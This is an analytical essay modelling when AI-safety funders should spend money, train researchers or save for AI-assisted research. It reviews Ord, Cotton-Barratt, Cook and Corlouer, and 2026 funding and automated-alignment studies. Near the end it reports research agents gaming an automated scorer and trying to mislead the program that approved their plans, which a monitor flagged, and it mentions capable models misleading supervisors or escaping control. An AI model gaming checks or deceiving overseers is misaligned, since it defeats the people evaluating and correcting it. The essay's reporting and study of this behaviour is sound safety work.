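However, the observed growth rate is not the same as g, because most of the community wasn't recruiting. If the field grew by 20 percent a year while its members spent a fifth of their time on training, full-time training would have made it grow by 100 percent a year, and the switch would come with one year left. But many newcomers may have joined because of news about AI rather than training, which would make g lower than the growth record suggests. A planner needs to know how many recruits each trainer adds, which can't be determined from the size of the field over time.

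A reader of Ord's essay argued that doing interesting research also attracts people interested in that research, while only talking about doing it attracts people who like to talk. If research makes the field grow by 10 percent a year, compared with 25 percent for training, and the deadline is known, the switch from training to research should come 5.1 years before the deadline instead of 4, because the field keeps growing during the research phase.

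### Ord's five considerations

Ord reached a similar conclusion in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). The experts he cited gave a median of 2040 or 2050 for roughly human-level AI, so he expected most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away. He recommended concentrating on growth and preparation for a decade, then doing more research on specific risks.

Ord's reason for delaying research is *nearsightedness*, the difficulty of judging far in advance which work will be useful. Someone who spends ten years on the safety of self-improving AI might learn that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved it anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have if done later.

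In the two-equation model, nearsightedness barely changes when a field should switch from growth to research. If the value of a year's research rises steadily and reaches ten times its starting level after 30 years, a field with a known deadline should switch with 3.5 years left instead of 4. Growth already delays research so much that the planner would do little of it in the early years, when it is worth least.

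The other four considerations favour early work:

- *Course setting* is finding out whether the effort is going in the right direction. Ord's example is a community that trains many specialists in one risk when it needs people with general skills. Correcting this early saves more wasted work.
- *Self-improvement* covers education, better time management, political influence and better-run organisations. It pays off early if the gains last and cost little to maintain.
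- *Growth* includes investment, fundraising and recruitment. Ord expected investment to double the labour a donor could buy in two or three decades. Recruitment could grow the movement by more than 10 percent a year until it had reached the people who were easiest to persuade.
- *Serial depth* matters because a long sequence of steps has to start early.

Ord wrote that an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work. At 25 percent growth a year, a hundredfold return takes about 18 years. He also warned that fast growth might change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

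Forecasts of an earlier deadline can reverse his advice. The November 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues implies a hazard of 38 to 92 percent a year until 2028, which is higher than g. A planner who expects the hazard to stay that high should put everyone on research now. The Metaculus forecast implies a hazard of about 10 percent a year, which still favours training. Course setting remains worthwhile in either case if it's quick, because a wrong direction wastes a larger share of the remaining time when the deadline is close.

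Ord allowed for some early research even when the deadline is forecast to be far off. It can show whether a risk is credible, attract academics and give a movement something concrete to recruit around. He valued this research for its effect on later work, so it is partly a form of training.

### Whether present work attracts later work

Training researchers is worthwhile only if work done now leads to more work later, and Cotton-Barratt's two models make opposite assumptions about this. If extra work today has no effect on later work, aiming at AI that arrives within 20 years is about three times as valuable as aiming at later AI. If extra work today keeps attracting more work, aiming at later AI is about one and a half times as valuable as aiming at AI that arrives within 20 years.

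Both results rest on five to eight guesses per ratio from his colleagues.

| Ratio | Number of guesses | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of early arrival to late arrival | 8 | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of current work to early AI, compared with late AI | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work by the deadline, late AI to early AI | 5 | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Work done so far, late AI to early AI | 5 | 3 | 1 to 10 |

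The first model uses the top three ratios, and the second uses the first and the last. Multiplying the lowest guesses and then the highest gives a range of 0.12 to 153 for the first model and 0.17 to 17 for the second. The colleagues discussed only the probabilities before giving their numbers. Cotton-Barratt thought better estimates might be easy to get.

He also considered the second model's assumptions unrealistic. Growth never levels off before the deadline, which favours late-AI work, just as unlimited recruitment favours endless training in the two-equation model. The geometric mean of the two models' estimates makes early-AI work about 1.5 times as valuable as late-AI work, but the range of guesses is too wide for this to mean much.

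Newer forecasts make both of his models favour work on early AI. The early period in the models ends in 2035. If the hazard is 10 percent a year from 2026, AI is about 1.5 times as likely to arrive by then as in the following 50 years. Replacing 0.22 with 1.5 and keeping the other 2015 medians makes early-AI work 22 times as valuable as late-AI work in the first model and 4.4 times as valuable in the second, though the other ratios have probably changed too.

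Cotton-Barratt doubted that people would choose work aimed at early AI without encouragement. If AI doesn't come soon, twenty years spent preparing for early AI will look like a waste, even if the decision was sensible at the time. He also concluded that work aimed at late AI is useful mainly because it attracts more people, so its planners should choose projects with that in mind.

### Capacity that the planner uses up

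In the second model by Cook and Corlouer, the community spends its capacity K, which includes money, at a rate x on direct work C:

K' = r K − x

C' = c x^η − λ C

The factor c lets direct work become more expensive as other groups compete for influence. Direct work includes putting safety ideas into current AI systems and asking developers or policymakers for favours. The probability of success is an S-shaped function of C alone. C decays continuously at a rate λ of 50 percent a year, so work keeps only 37 percent of its value after two years.

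Cook and Corlouer call spending the stock *crunching*. A favour is gone once the community has asked for it, whereas a researcher who stops training can keep working. They assumed that K grows by 40 percent a year at first and 20 percent eventually, without anyone having to choose between training and research. To set the difficulty, they guessed the chance of success if the community spent half its capacity in a year and AGI arrived that year. The guesses were 50, 25 and 10 percent for the easy, medium and hard cases.

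The best schedule is to spend 5 to 10 percent of capacity a year if the median arrival date is 2030, and up to about 3 percent a year if it is 2040 or 2050. One reader found it strange that the heaviest spending begins after the most likely arrival date, and asked whether this refuted the model.

Much of the strangeness comes from "most likely", which refers to the peak of the forecast. A log-normal forecast has a long right tail, so its peak is much earlier than its median. The three forecasts have medians of 2030, 2040 and 2050, but they peak at about 2024, 2027 and 2033. AI has an 83 to 89 percent chance of arriving after the peak, so it is sensible to save some capacity for later years.

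The reader has more reason to be suspicious of the growth rate. As a rough rule in this model, crunching should increase as long as capacity grows faster than the discount rate plus the rate at which the arrival density falls. The density of the 2040 forecast never falls faster than 5.7 percent a year. Adding the 2 percent discount rate gives 7.7 percent, far below the 20 percent growth in capacity, so under this forecast the community never has a reason to stop increasing its crunching. If capacity grew by only 5 percent a year, crunching would peak in early 2029, less than two years after the most likely arrival date.

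The late crunch therefore depends on the community's capacity growing by at least 20 percent a year for decades, which would make it about 270 times as large by 2050. Forethought's figure of 10 to 25 percent is for past growth, and Ord expected recruitment to level off once a movement had reached the people most likely to join. A planner who also expects recruitment to level off should crunch earlier than Cook and Corlouer's schedules suggest.

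Cook and Corlouer thought their main model, which splits spending between research and influence, was more useful for giving advice. Their second model requires the community to sort activities into those that build capacity and those that use it up, and many do both. A safety team that puts a new method into a company's AI system uses up some goodwill, but it also trains its members and may earn the company's trust.

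## A numerical model of spending on research and influence

In Cook and Corlouer's main model, the single funder divides its spending between research and influence. *Research* here means the ability to make AGI go well given full control of the system, including technical knowledge, trained researchers and safe models. *Influence*, as before, is control over how AGI is developed. A funder usually wants some of each, because a safety method does no good if the company building AGI ignores it.

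### Stocks and preparedness

Money, research and influence each have a law of motion:

M' = r(t) M − x_R − x_I

R' = x_R^(η_R) R^(α_R) − δ_R R

I' = c(t) x_I^(η_I) I^(α_I) − δ_I I

The subscripts stand for research and influence. Each has its own parallelization exponent η and exponent α, which makes further progress easier (if positive) or harder (if negative) as the stock grows. A stock goes out of date at rate δ. The factor c(t) measures how much influence a given sum buys, and it falls as competitors enter.

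The two stocks combine into a single number, *preparedness*, which takes the place of R in the earlier S-shaped success function:

S = (γ R^ρ + (1 − γ) I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

One online copy of the post omits the reciprocal in the success function, which would make the probability greater than 1, and has a sign that would make influence grow instead of decay.

The weight γ sets the relative importance of research, and Cook put it at 0.6. The parameter ρ sets how well one stock can replace the other. The table shows the effect of ρ for a funder with an invented 25 units of research and 5 of influence.

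| Substitutability ρ | Preparedness now | With research doubled | With influence doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect substitutes) | 17 | 32 | 19 |
| 0.3 (Cook's choice) | 14 | 24 | 18 |
| −10 (very poor substitutes) | 5 | 5 | 11 |

When research and influence are very poor substitutes, preparedness depends on whichever stock is scarcer, and adding to the other doesn't help. Cook and Corlouer estimated that the community had much more research than influence, so in that case the best schedule is to spend heavily on influence immediately. When research and influence are perfect substitutes, nearly all the money goes to research, which lasts longer and suffers less from crowding.

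### Where the inputs come from

The table lists some of Cook's estimates for the model's forty or so inputs.

| Input | Best guess | 90 percent range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money committed to AI risk | $4 billion | $1–15 billion | Roughly 15 percent of the effective altruism community's estimated $32.3 billion |
| Growth of money at first | 20% a year | 5–40% | The community's growth since 2015 |
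| Growth of money eventually | 8.5% a year | 3–15% | Long-run return on US shares |
| Exponent η for influence | 0.2 | 0.1–0.5 | Judgement |
| Yearly loss of research | 3% | 1–20% | A guess at how much work on today's language models would still be useful in 2050 |
| Yearly loss of influence | 25% | 15–300% | Judgement |
| Lowest value of c(t), compared with 2015 | 0.02 | 0.001–0.1 | Judgement |

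Influence goes out of date quickly because the companies a community has influence over may lose their lead. With these guesses, influence bought eight years before AGI arrives keeps 14 percent of its value, while research keeps 79 percent. This is a reason to buy influence late.

Competition is a reason to buy influence early. Cook put c(t) at 0.6 in 2022 and expected it to fall to 0.02, so the same spending would eventually add influence at a thirtieth of the 2022 rate. He described this floor as influence becoming 50 times more expensive than in 2015, but the low exponent makes the real cost far higher. To add influence as fast as in 2022 from the same starting stock, a funder would have to spend 30⁵ (about 24 million) times as much. Under these inputs, influence is practically impossible to buy once competition peaks. This fits Cook and Corlouer's finding that the best schedule splits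 money about evenly between research and influence in the 2020s, then cuts influence spending more sharply.

### Solving the model

At every date, the last dollar must be worth the same in research, in influence and in the bank:

v_R η_R x_R^(η_R−1) R^(α_R) = v_I η_I c x_I^(η_I−1) I^(α_I) = v_M

The shadow values follow the usual rule, with its minus sign:

v_M' = −∂ℋ/∂M, v_R' = −∂ℋ/∂R, v_I' = −∂ℋ/∂I

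This gives six linked equations, three for the stocks and three for their shadow values. As in the basic model, the funder knows the stocks today, and the other three conditions apply at the end of the period, in 2100. Because there are conditions at both ends, this is a *boundary value problem*.

Cook and Corlouer used a numerical routine from SciPy, a free library of scientific software. The routine starts with a guess at all six paths, measures how far they are from satisfying the equations, and corrects them until the errors are small. A different first guess can lead to a different schedule. Their further search reduces this problem but does not remove it.

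The search may have missed a better schedule, which makes the recommended spending rate more uncertain than the reported gains. Anyone can check how well a schedule does, whether or not it is the best one, by running the stocks forward and adding up the chances of success. A better schedule would increase the gain, but it might spend at a very different rate.

### What the best schedules look like

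The table shows the average share of money that the best schedule spends each year from 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets are the increase in the discounted chance of success over spending a constant 4 percent a year, split evenly between research and influence.

| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (+37.6%) | 18% (+18.4%) | 15% (+11.8%) |
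| Medium | 30% (+39.3%) | 12% (+14.9%) | 10% (+12.0%) |
| Hard | 35% (+12.3%) | 6–8% (+5.85%) | 5–9% (+1.55%) |

The post's averages for the last two cells vary between passages, so in effect it gives ranges for them. One passage puts the gain in the medium case with a 2040 median at around 30 percent, twice the figure in the table. The gains are proportional, so a 14.9 percent gain would raise a 30 percent chance of success to about 34.5 percent.

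Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5 percent of their money a year, and in some cases up to 35 percent. They estimated that funders spent no more than 3 percent in 2022. A $4 billion fund spending 12 percent would spend $480 million in one year, more than the $365 million that Cook estimated everyone had spent on AI risk in total by 2022.

A harder problem raises early spending if the median deadline is 2030 and lowers it if the median is 2040 or 2050. A funder facing a hard problem has time to save enough to reach the steep part of the S-curve if the deadline is distant, but not if it is near.

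In the hard case with a 2030 median, spending exactly what the fund earns does slightly worse than spending a constant 4 percent. The best schedule beats the first policy by 15 percent and the second by 12.3 percent. This is odd because the first policy spends about 20 percent of the fund at first and 8.5 percent later, much closer to the best rate of 35 percent. It probably does worse because, with an S-curve, a policy between rushing and waiting can be worse than either. Part of the difference may be an artefact, because the calculation for the constant 4 percent runs beyond 2100 and the one for the best schedule does not.

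Cook and Corlouer also calculated that in their standard case, 10 percent more money ($400 million) raises the discounted chance of success from 0.317 to 0.332, and 50 percent more raises it to 0.386. On these figures, switching from a constant 4 percent to the best schedule in the medium case with a 2040 median is worth about as much as a third more money. The comparison is rough because the standard case has a somewhat steeper S-curve.

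### Schedules that allow for uncertain inputs

All these schedules assume that the funder knows every input. In November 2022 Cook added a *Monte Carlo* simulation, which repeatedly draws the inputs at random from ranges of plausible values and finds the policy that does best on average. Investment returns also varied at random, so the fund could shrink.

The best fixed spending rate was 4 to 6 percent a year. When the rate could change once, in 2030, the best policy was to spend about 8 percent a year before then and about 6 percent afterwards. Cook called the results preliminary because he had drawn few samples. The results also assume that some spending is possible after a late warning that AGI is near, and he thought the best rates would probably be higher without that assumption.

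The constant 4 percent in the table above falls within the Monte Carlo's best range for a fixed rate. It underperforms schedules designed for one known set of inputs by up to 39 percent, but no fixed rate can match those schedules in every case. A rate of 12 percent suits the years before a 2040 deadline but would drain the fund if AGI came in 2080. The Monte Carlo therefore supports a much smaller change than the main results do, from at most 3 percent a year to perhaps 5 or 8 percent. The smaller change is probably the better guide for a funder who doubts the inputs.

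### Why serial and parallel research both speed up spending

Cook and Corlouer left unexplained why the best schedule spends faster in the serial case (α_R = −0.5), as it does in the parallel case (α_R = 0.5). A change of variable explains much of the serial result. Ignoring the loss of old research, define

Z = R^(1−α) / (1 − α)

Then Z' = x^η, so Z accumulates exactly as progress does in the basic model. The exponent α affects only how Z turns into research. Research is proportional to Z to the power 2/3 when α = −0.5, so each further unit of Z adds less research than the last, and to Z squared when α = 0.5, so each further unit adds more.

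In the earlier example with two possible arrival dates, where α is zero, the funder spends 2.29 of its four units of money in the first year. If it starts with one unit of research, it spends 2.51 that year when research gets harder and 1.80 when research gets easier. Serial research, like a concave success function, moves spending earlier because later work adds less.

On this reasoning, the parallel result is the one that needs another explanation, and the S-curve provides it. With Cook's estimates of past spending, the community had about 26 units of research in 2022. With that much research, each dollar buys about five times as much new research at α = 0.5 as at α = 0. Because of crowding, matching that increase at α = 0 would take more than 200 times the money. As before, a rich funder should spend quickly to reach the steep part of the S-curve.

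The same effect makes saving better for a poor funder in the serial case, where research is more expensive by as much as it is cheaper in the parallel case. Influence may explain why serial research nevertheless speeds up spending. At ρ = 0.3, research and influence substitute for each other fairly well, so a funder who finds research expensive should move money towards influence, which is cheapest now. Setting γ to 1 would test this explanation by removing influence from the model. If serial research then no longer speeds up spending, influence was the reason.

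### One funder or many

Trammell thought the model's approach was largely right for a funder that controls all the money, as long as nobody else's behaviour depends on what it does. A funder with only part of the budget has to consider how the others will respond, which makes its problem a game. Such games quickly become too hard to solve as the model gets more realistic. Trammell said he had reached different conclusions partly because he treated the problem as a game.

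The difference is large for a small funder. Suppose the best rate for the whole community is 12 percent a year, the other funders spend 3 percent, and one funder holds a tenth of the money. To bring the total up to 12 percent by itself, that funder would have to spend 93 percent of its money in the first year, leaving almost nothing for the second. The other funders might also respond by cutting their own spending. Individual funders therefore cannot follow a community-wide rate on their own.

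Cook replied that he had started the project with a narrower field in mind, preventing AI-caused suffering on an enormous scale, which had essentially one large funder. He agreed that the assumption fits existential risk funding less well, but he thought it still worked well enough because the funders share a goal and their work probably doesn't much change what AI companies do. Trammell wasn't sure which approach was the better guide.

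Trammell also thought the model contained mistakes large enough to make its numbers unreliable. His example was that the value of spending after a late warning depends on the units used for money. Cook replied that the main results include no spending after a warning, which answers this objection, but he had not yet worked through the other mistakes on Trammell's list.

### Other objections

Cook and Corlouer suggest accounting for research the funder doesn't pay for by adding a term to R' for other people's work, or by letting the research stock grow by itself. Growth in proportion to the stock leads to runaway progress, so they prefer growth that slows as the stock gets larger. They argue that a little outside research doesn't change the schedule, and that with a lot of it the funder's schedule hardly matters. They leave out the middle case, in which outside research brings the field to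 the start of the steep part and the funder's money then does the most good. A funder who expects this case should hold some money back.

Influence might also lead to policies that slow AI development, but the model leaves this out because its forecast is fixed. Cook and Corlouer expected the omission to matter little if AGI comes soon and more if it comes late.

The exponents stay constant, so in the model a funder can go from 3 percent to 30 percent at once with no penalty beyond ordinary crowding. In practice, someone has to find and check the projects. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post recruiting for the funder Coefficient Giving, claims that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but that very few advisers can identify and vet opportunities. A new grantmaker would probably direct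 more than $30 million in the first year. The post is a job advertisement, so it may overstate the shortage. If the post is right, returns depend on how fast spending has grown as well as on its level, and the best schedule should raise spending over a few years instead of all at once.

### The 2022 inputs four years later

The estimate of $4 billion was out of date within three weeks. Of the $32.3 billion behind it, $17 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Without his fortune, the same 15 percent share comes to $2.3 billion, and the growth rate falls from about 21 percent a year to about 6 percent. With constant growth of 5 percent, the best schedule that Cook and Corlouer found still spends more than funders were spending.

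Since then, money for AI safety has grown rapidly. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The organisation expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

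Other funders have grown too. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that Longview Philanthropy directed more than $60 million in 2025 and that the total on Longview's website rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026. Macroscopic Ventures planned to give $100 million in 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20 million to $40 million. The *Bulletin* warns that its figures are often best guesses and that some money may be counted twice. Coefficient Giving is still by far the largest funder, so the field now resembles one dominant funder surrounded by smaller ones. The single-funder model is more useful to the dominant funder than to the others, but even the dominant funder has to predict what the others will do.

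Much more money may become available. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, PierreChuzeville (2026) cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate of about $370 billion in philanthropic assets and aims to model how much could reach AI safety after the owners sell their holdings and choose causes. Cook's 15 percent share would put the amount at about $55 billion, nearly four times the top of his range. That is probably too high, because most of these owners have not committed their money to AI safety.

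A funder that expects a large inflow of money from new donors should spend its own money faster. Because of crowding, a dollar achieves more while the field is short of money, and the new donors can pay for later work. Cook and Corlouer tried adding a steady inflow of new funders and doubted that it would change their advice much, but an inflow many times the size of the original fund could have a larger effect.

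The median Metaculus forecast for AGI went from 18 years away in October 2022 to seven in February 2026. That is close to the eight years in the model's 2030 column, where the best schedules spend 25 to 35 percent a year.

Whether funders now spend that much depends on how much money they have. A billion dollars a year is 25 percent of a $4 billion fund, which would be in line with the model's short forecast. It is less than 7 percent of $15 billion, the top of Cook's range, and less than 2 percent of $55 billion. A funder who wants to use the model today should therefore first update its estimates of how much money it has and how much more will come in before AGI arrives.

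## Late warnings and AI-assisted research

The schedules so far assume that the funder doesn't know when it is in the last months before AI arrives, and that a dollar spent in those months buys no more research than it would have bought earlier. But the funder may learn that AI is close and spend its remaining money with a known date in mind, and by then AI systems may do much of the safety research themselves. Either possibility gives the funder a reason to hold money back.

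### A warning of fixed length

Cook and Corlouer call the first case a *fire alarm*. The funder learns that AGI is exactly τ years away and can spend a fraction φ of its money before then. In the basic model, spending at a steady rate during the warning adds

P(M) = τ^(1−η_w) (φM)^(η_w)

units of progress, where η_w is the parallelization exponent during the warning. Unspent money therefore has a *terminal payoff*, a value at the end of the schedule. Dickens's model, set out in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, also gives leftover money a value, but only after friendly AGI has arrived. Money held at a warning can still help to make AGI friendly.

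Cook based the length on how far a less cautious laboratory would trail a leader that had AGI but held it back for safety reasons. He guessed half a year, with a range of one month to two years. He put the spendable fraction at 10 percent, with a range of 1 to 50 percent, because a funder may doubt that the alarm is real, hold assets that take time to sell, or make grants too slowly.

He also expected poor returns after the alarm, with exponents of 0.05 for research and 0.1 for influence, compared with 0.3 and 0.2 before it. At 0.05, doubling spending produces only 3.5 percent more research. People may panic and duplicate each other's work, the most useful research may happen only inside secure laboratories, and money may motivate people less if they think AGI is near. But researchers would know what AGI looks like, could carry out a plan prepared in advance, and could take steps that would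 earlier have damaged their reputations.

Even with these low returns, a six-month warning during which 10 percent of the money could be spent raised the discounted chance of success by 36 percent. A one-year warning with 20 percent spendable raised it by 56 percent. If these runs start from the standard case, the chance rises from 0.32 to 0.43 with the six-month warning and to 0.49 with the one-year warning. Starting with 50 percent more money raises it only to 0.39. Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders need a way to recognise when AGI is close and a plan for that period.

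Most of the difference between the two warnings probably comes from time rather than money. In the formula above, with η_w at 0.05, doubling τ multiplies progress by 1.93, while doubling φ multiplies it by 1.04. Even with η_w at 0.3, the factors are 1.62 and 1.23.

Part of the gain may be an artefact. The published equations weight the result of a warning at date t by the forecast probability that AGI arrives at t, although AGI actually arrives half a year after the warning. This gives the funder with a warning six months more than the forecast implies.

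### Why a warning might raise earlier spending

Cook and Corlouer found that the alarm also raises spending before it comes. They called this perhaps unexpected and did not explain it. The growth rule suggests the opposite. Let b be the extra yearly return on a dollar in the bank from the chance that a warning comes and the dollar is then useful. The rule becomes

x'/x = (r + b − m) / (1 − η)

Effort grows faster than before, so for the same budget it should start lower.

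The earlier example with two possible dates can help test some explanations. In this version, a warning comes at the end of year one or year four, instead of AI itself. Where success is linear, the funder then has six months to spend a tenth of its remaining money. The figures are illustrative.

| Version of the example | Spending in year one |
|---|---|
| Linear success, no warning | 2.29 |
| Linear success, same exponent during the warning | 2.03 |
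| Linear success, exponent of 0.05 during the warning | 2.23 |
| S-shaped success, no warning | 1.3 |
| S-shaped success, warning adds one unit of progress regardless of money | 3.4 |

With ordinary returns, the warning lowers early spending, as the rule predicts. It has almost no effect when the returns exponent is 0.05, because the amount of last-minute work hardly depends on how much money the funder has saved. Low returns can therefore explain why a funder wouldn't save for the warning, but not why it would spend more.

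With an S-curve, a warning can make the funder spend earlier. In the last two rows, the curve is centred at 3 units of progress and has a steepness of 2. Without a warning, the funder can't afford enough early work to get near 3 units by the first date, so it saves for the second. The warning adds one unit, which brings the steep part of the curve within reach by the first date, and the funder spends most of its money in year one. The warning acts like extra wealth, which also speeds up spending under an S-curve.

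Another candidate is the link between earlier and later work. Cook assumed that doubling the research done before the alarm makes research during it 23 percent more productive, which directly favors early spending. Running the full model without this link, and then with a linear success function, would show how much each contributes.

Cook's Monte Carlo simulation gave spending after the alarm the same returns as spending before it. Its result agrees with the second row, since Cook expected faster spending to be best without an alarm. A warning can therefore raise or lower early spending, depending mainly on how much last-minute work relies on money.

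The size of the 36 percent gain is less reliable than its sign. Trammell's objection that the value of spending after a warning depends on the units of money applies here, because the exponent changes after the alarm. If a funder with 26 units of research spends $200 million on research in the six months, its research stock grows by 7 percent when money is counted in millions of dollars but by less than 1 percent when it is counted in single dollars. Cook planned to use the same exponent throughout and multiply the returns after the alarm by a constant, which removes the problem. If that constant is 1, spending $400 million in six months adds 3.7 units, about as much as ten months of ordinary spending at $142 million a year.

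### Productivity that rises as AI improves

The other way to represent the final stretch is to let research get easier over time. In the basic model, progress becomes

R' = a(t) x^η

where a(t) is research productivity. The condition for the last dollar becomes

v_R a η x^(η−1) = v_M

If a grows at a rate of p a year, the growth rule gains one term:

x'/x = (r + p − m) / (1 − η)

Rising productivity therefore counts like extra interest. A dollar held for a year grows by r, and each dollar also buys more research.

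For the earlier funder with a constant hazard and a five-year median, m is 15.9 percent and r is 8 percent, so effort rises over time only if productivity grows by more than about 7.9 percent a year. This threshold doesn't depend on η. The table uses η = 0.3 and a $4 billion fund.

| Growth of productivity per year | Share of money spent per year | Growth of effort per year | Spending rate at the start |
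|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.2% | −11.2% | $769 million |
| 5% | 12.1% | −4.1% | $484 million |
| 7.9% | 8.0% | 0% | $320 million |
| 10% | 4.9% | +3.1% | $198 million |
| 13% | 0.7% | +7.3% | $26 million |

If productivity grows by more than 13.5 percent a year, a rate that doubles it about every five years, no best schedule exists because waiting another year is always an improvement. That is slow growth by the standards of AI. However, the result depends on productivity growing forever and on the funder having time to use it.

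In a more realistic version, the gain is limited to a short productive stretch that follows four ordinary years. During this stretch, the same spending produces A times as much progress. With linear success and no interest, the last dollar is worth the same in both periods when the yearly spending rate in the second is A^(1/(1−η)) times the rate in the first. At η = 0.3, that is 4.8 times the rate for a threefold gain and 27 times for a tenfold gain. The next table shows how much of its money the funder should keep for the productive stretch.

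| Gain in productivity | Lasts 3 months | Lasts 6 months | Lasts 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 11% | 27% |
| 3 times | 23% | 38% | 64% |
| 10 times | 63% | 77% | 91% |

The last column matches the AI Futures Project's estimate, used by Gan, of the time a full-speed takeoff would last.

Cook and Corlouer suggested two ways to include AI tools in their model: setting high returns during the alarm or letting research get cheaper over time. They did not expect leaving these tools out to have a large effect. The table suggests it could, if AI makes research several times more productive for more than a few months.

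### What AI researchers achieved in 2026

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how well Anthropic's AI agents could reduce ten kinds of model misbehavior, including lying under pressure, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each kind, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier results, proposed a training method, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public tests. A method scored zero if it failed to improve the model's score on any one of the tests, and the researchers rejected it if it damaged the model's general ability.

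For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on another test the agents never saw. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, but not to unseen tests when the agents optimised a single test. The improvements were partial. In two runs on giving in to users, the best methods closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap to a perfect score.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, though, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues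 did not treat it as a direct comparison.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the training chips, and a human researcher cost $150, so a dollar bought about 38 times as many agent hours. Cheaper labour enters the basic model inside the crowding term, so if agent hours crowd each other as human hours do, this multiplies progress by only 38^0.3, or about three. By the same reasoning, effort should rise over time for a funder with a five-year median only if the amount of research labour a dollar buys grows by about 26 percent a year.

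A second experiment is closer to the situation a funder would be waiting for. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples, it raised the model's score on an automated audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released version. The audit covered the same ten failures Sonnet had worked on, so the result doesn't show how it would do on others.

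A monitoring program also flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods (2.4 percent) for cheating. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, and in eight it tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. None of the methods the researchers reported had been flagged. The monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may share the agents' blind spots.

An earlier study, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reported a more dramatic result on a narrower problem, *weak-to-strong supervision*, which means training a strong model with feedback from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for humans supervising an AI more capable than themselves. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered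 97 percent in five more days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

The methods transferred unevenly. The best one recovered 94 percent of the gap on mathematics and 47 percent on coding, while the second-best made performance on coding worse. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. The half-point improvement was within the noise. They suspected their adaptation was at fault, since they had tried only one simple way of reading the model's preferences.

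The two studies disagree about how much human direction helps. In the earlier one, giving each agent a different, vague starting point led to much faster progress, because agents without one soon settled on similar ideas. In the later one, starting agents with a specific human idea made no difference. Both findings are consistent with crowding among AI agents, which they can reduce by sharing results or starting in different places. Neither study varied the number of agents enough to estimate an exponent.

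### Limits on waiting for AI researchers

Both studies chose problems that a program can score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that much of alignment research can't be scored this way. A laboratory can't safely release a powerful AI to see whether it misbehaves, so researchers have to judge what indirect evidence implies. Human judgement is often systematically wrong on such questions, and training AI on human approval would teach it to make the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice.

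Bowkis and colleagues also worry about combining evidence, because agents that share training data and methods will tend to make the same mistakes. For illustration, if the errors of any two studies have a correlation of 0.1, a hundred studies provide about as much evidence as nine independent ones, and no number of studies provides more than ten independent ones would. A funder that counts studies would then overestimate its progress R and might stop work too early. Bowkis and colleagues note that other sciences correct such mistakes over time, but an overconfident judgement about a dangerous AI could lead to its release before anyone finds the error.

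The productive stretch may also not come, or may be too short to use well. If the funder gives it only an even chance of coming, the gain A counts for half as much. With a threefold gain over six months, this lowers the best reserve from 38 to 18 percent. The effect is about the same if the funder can spend only a tenth of its reserve in time, as Cook guessed for the alarm, because 0.1^0.3 is about one half. Spending a reserve of 38 percent of $4 billion in those six months means a rate of about $3 billion a year, three times the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to commit in all of 2026.

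Computing power and waiting time also limit the gain. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that raises safety research from 5 percent of its compute to all of it learns only 2.74 times as fast, so learning speed grows with roughly the cube root of compute. Chen and colleagues could test hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour. They warn that some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, so alignment research may speed up less than capability research, where feedback is easier to get. By Amdahl's law, if a fifth of the work continues at its old pace, the whole job speeds up less than fivefold, even when agents do the rest a hundred times faster.

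Some early work makes the later work possible. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to optimise if nobody has built a test for a failure, and Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to move from having ideas to designing evaluations. Bowkis and colleagues expect that humans will at first set the targets and directions and judge whether the evidence is sufficient. In the model, *a* therefore depends on earlier progress as well as on the date. If the gain *A* is proportional to the preparation the funder has paid for, a funder that saves everything for the productive stretch gets no gain.

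The gain from AI assistance may also arrive together with the danger, because the models best able to do safety research will be the ones most able to mislead their supervisors or escape control. Research done with their help can protect people only after it is finished, so any protection from the start has to come from research completed before these models exist.

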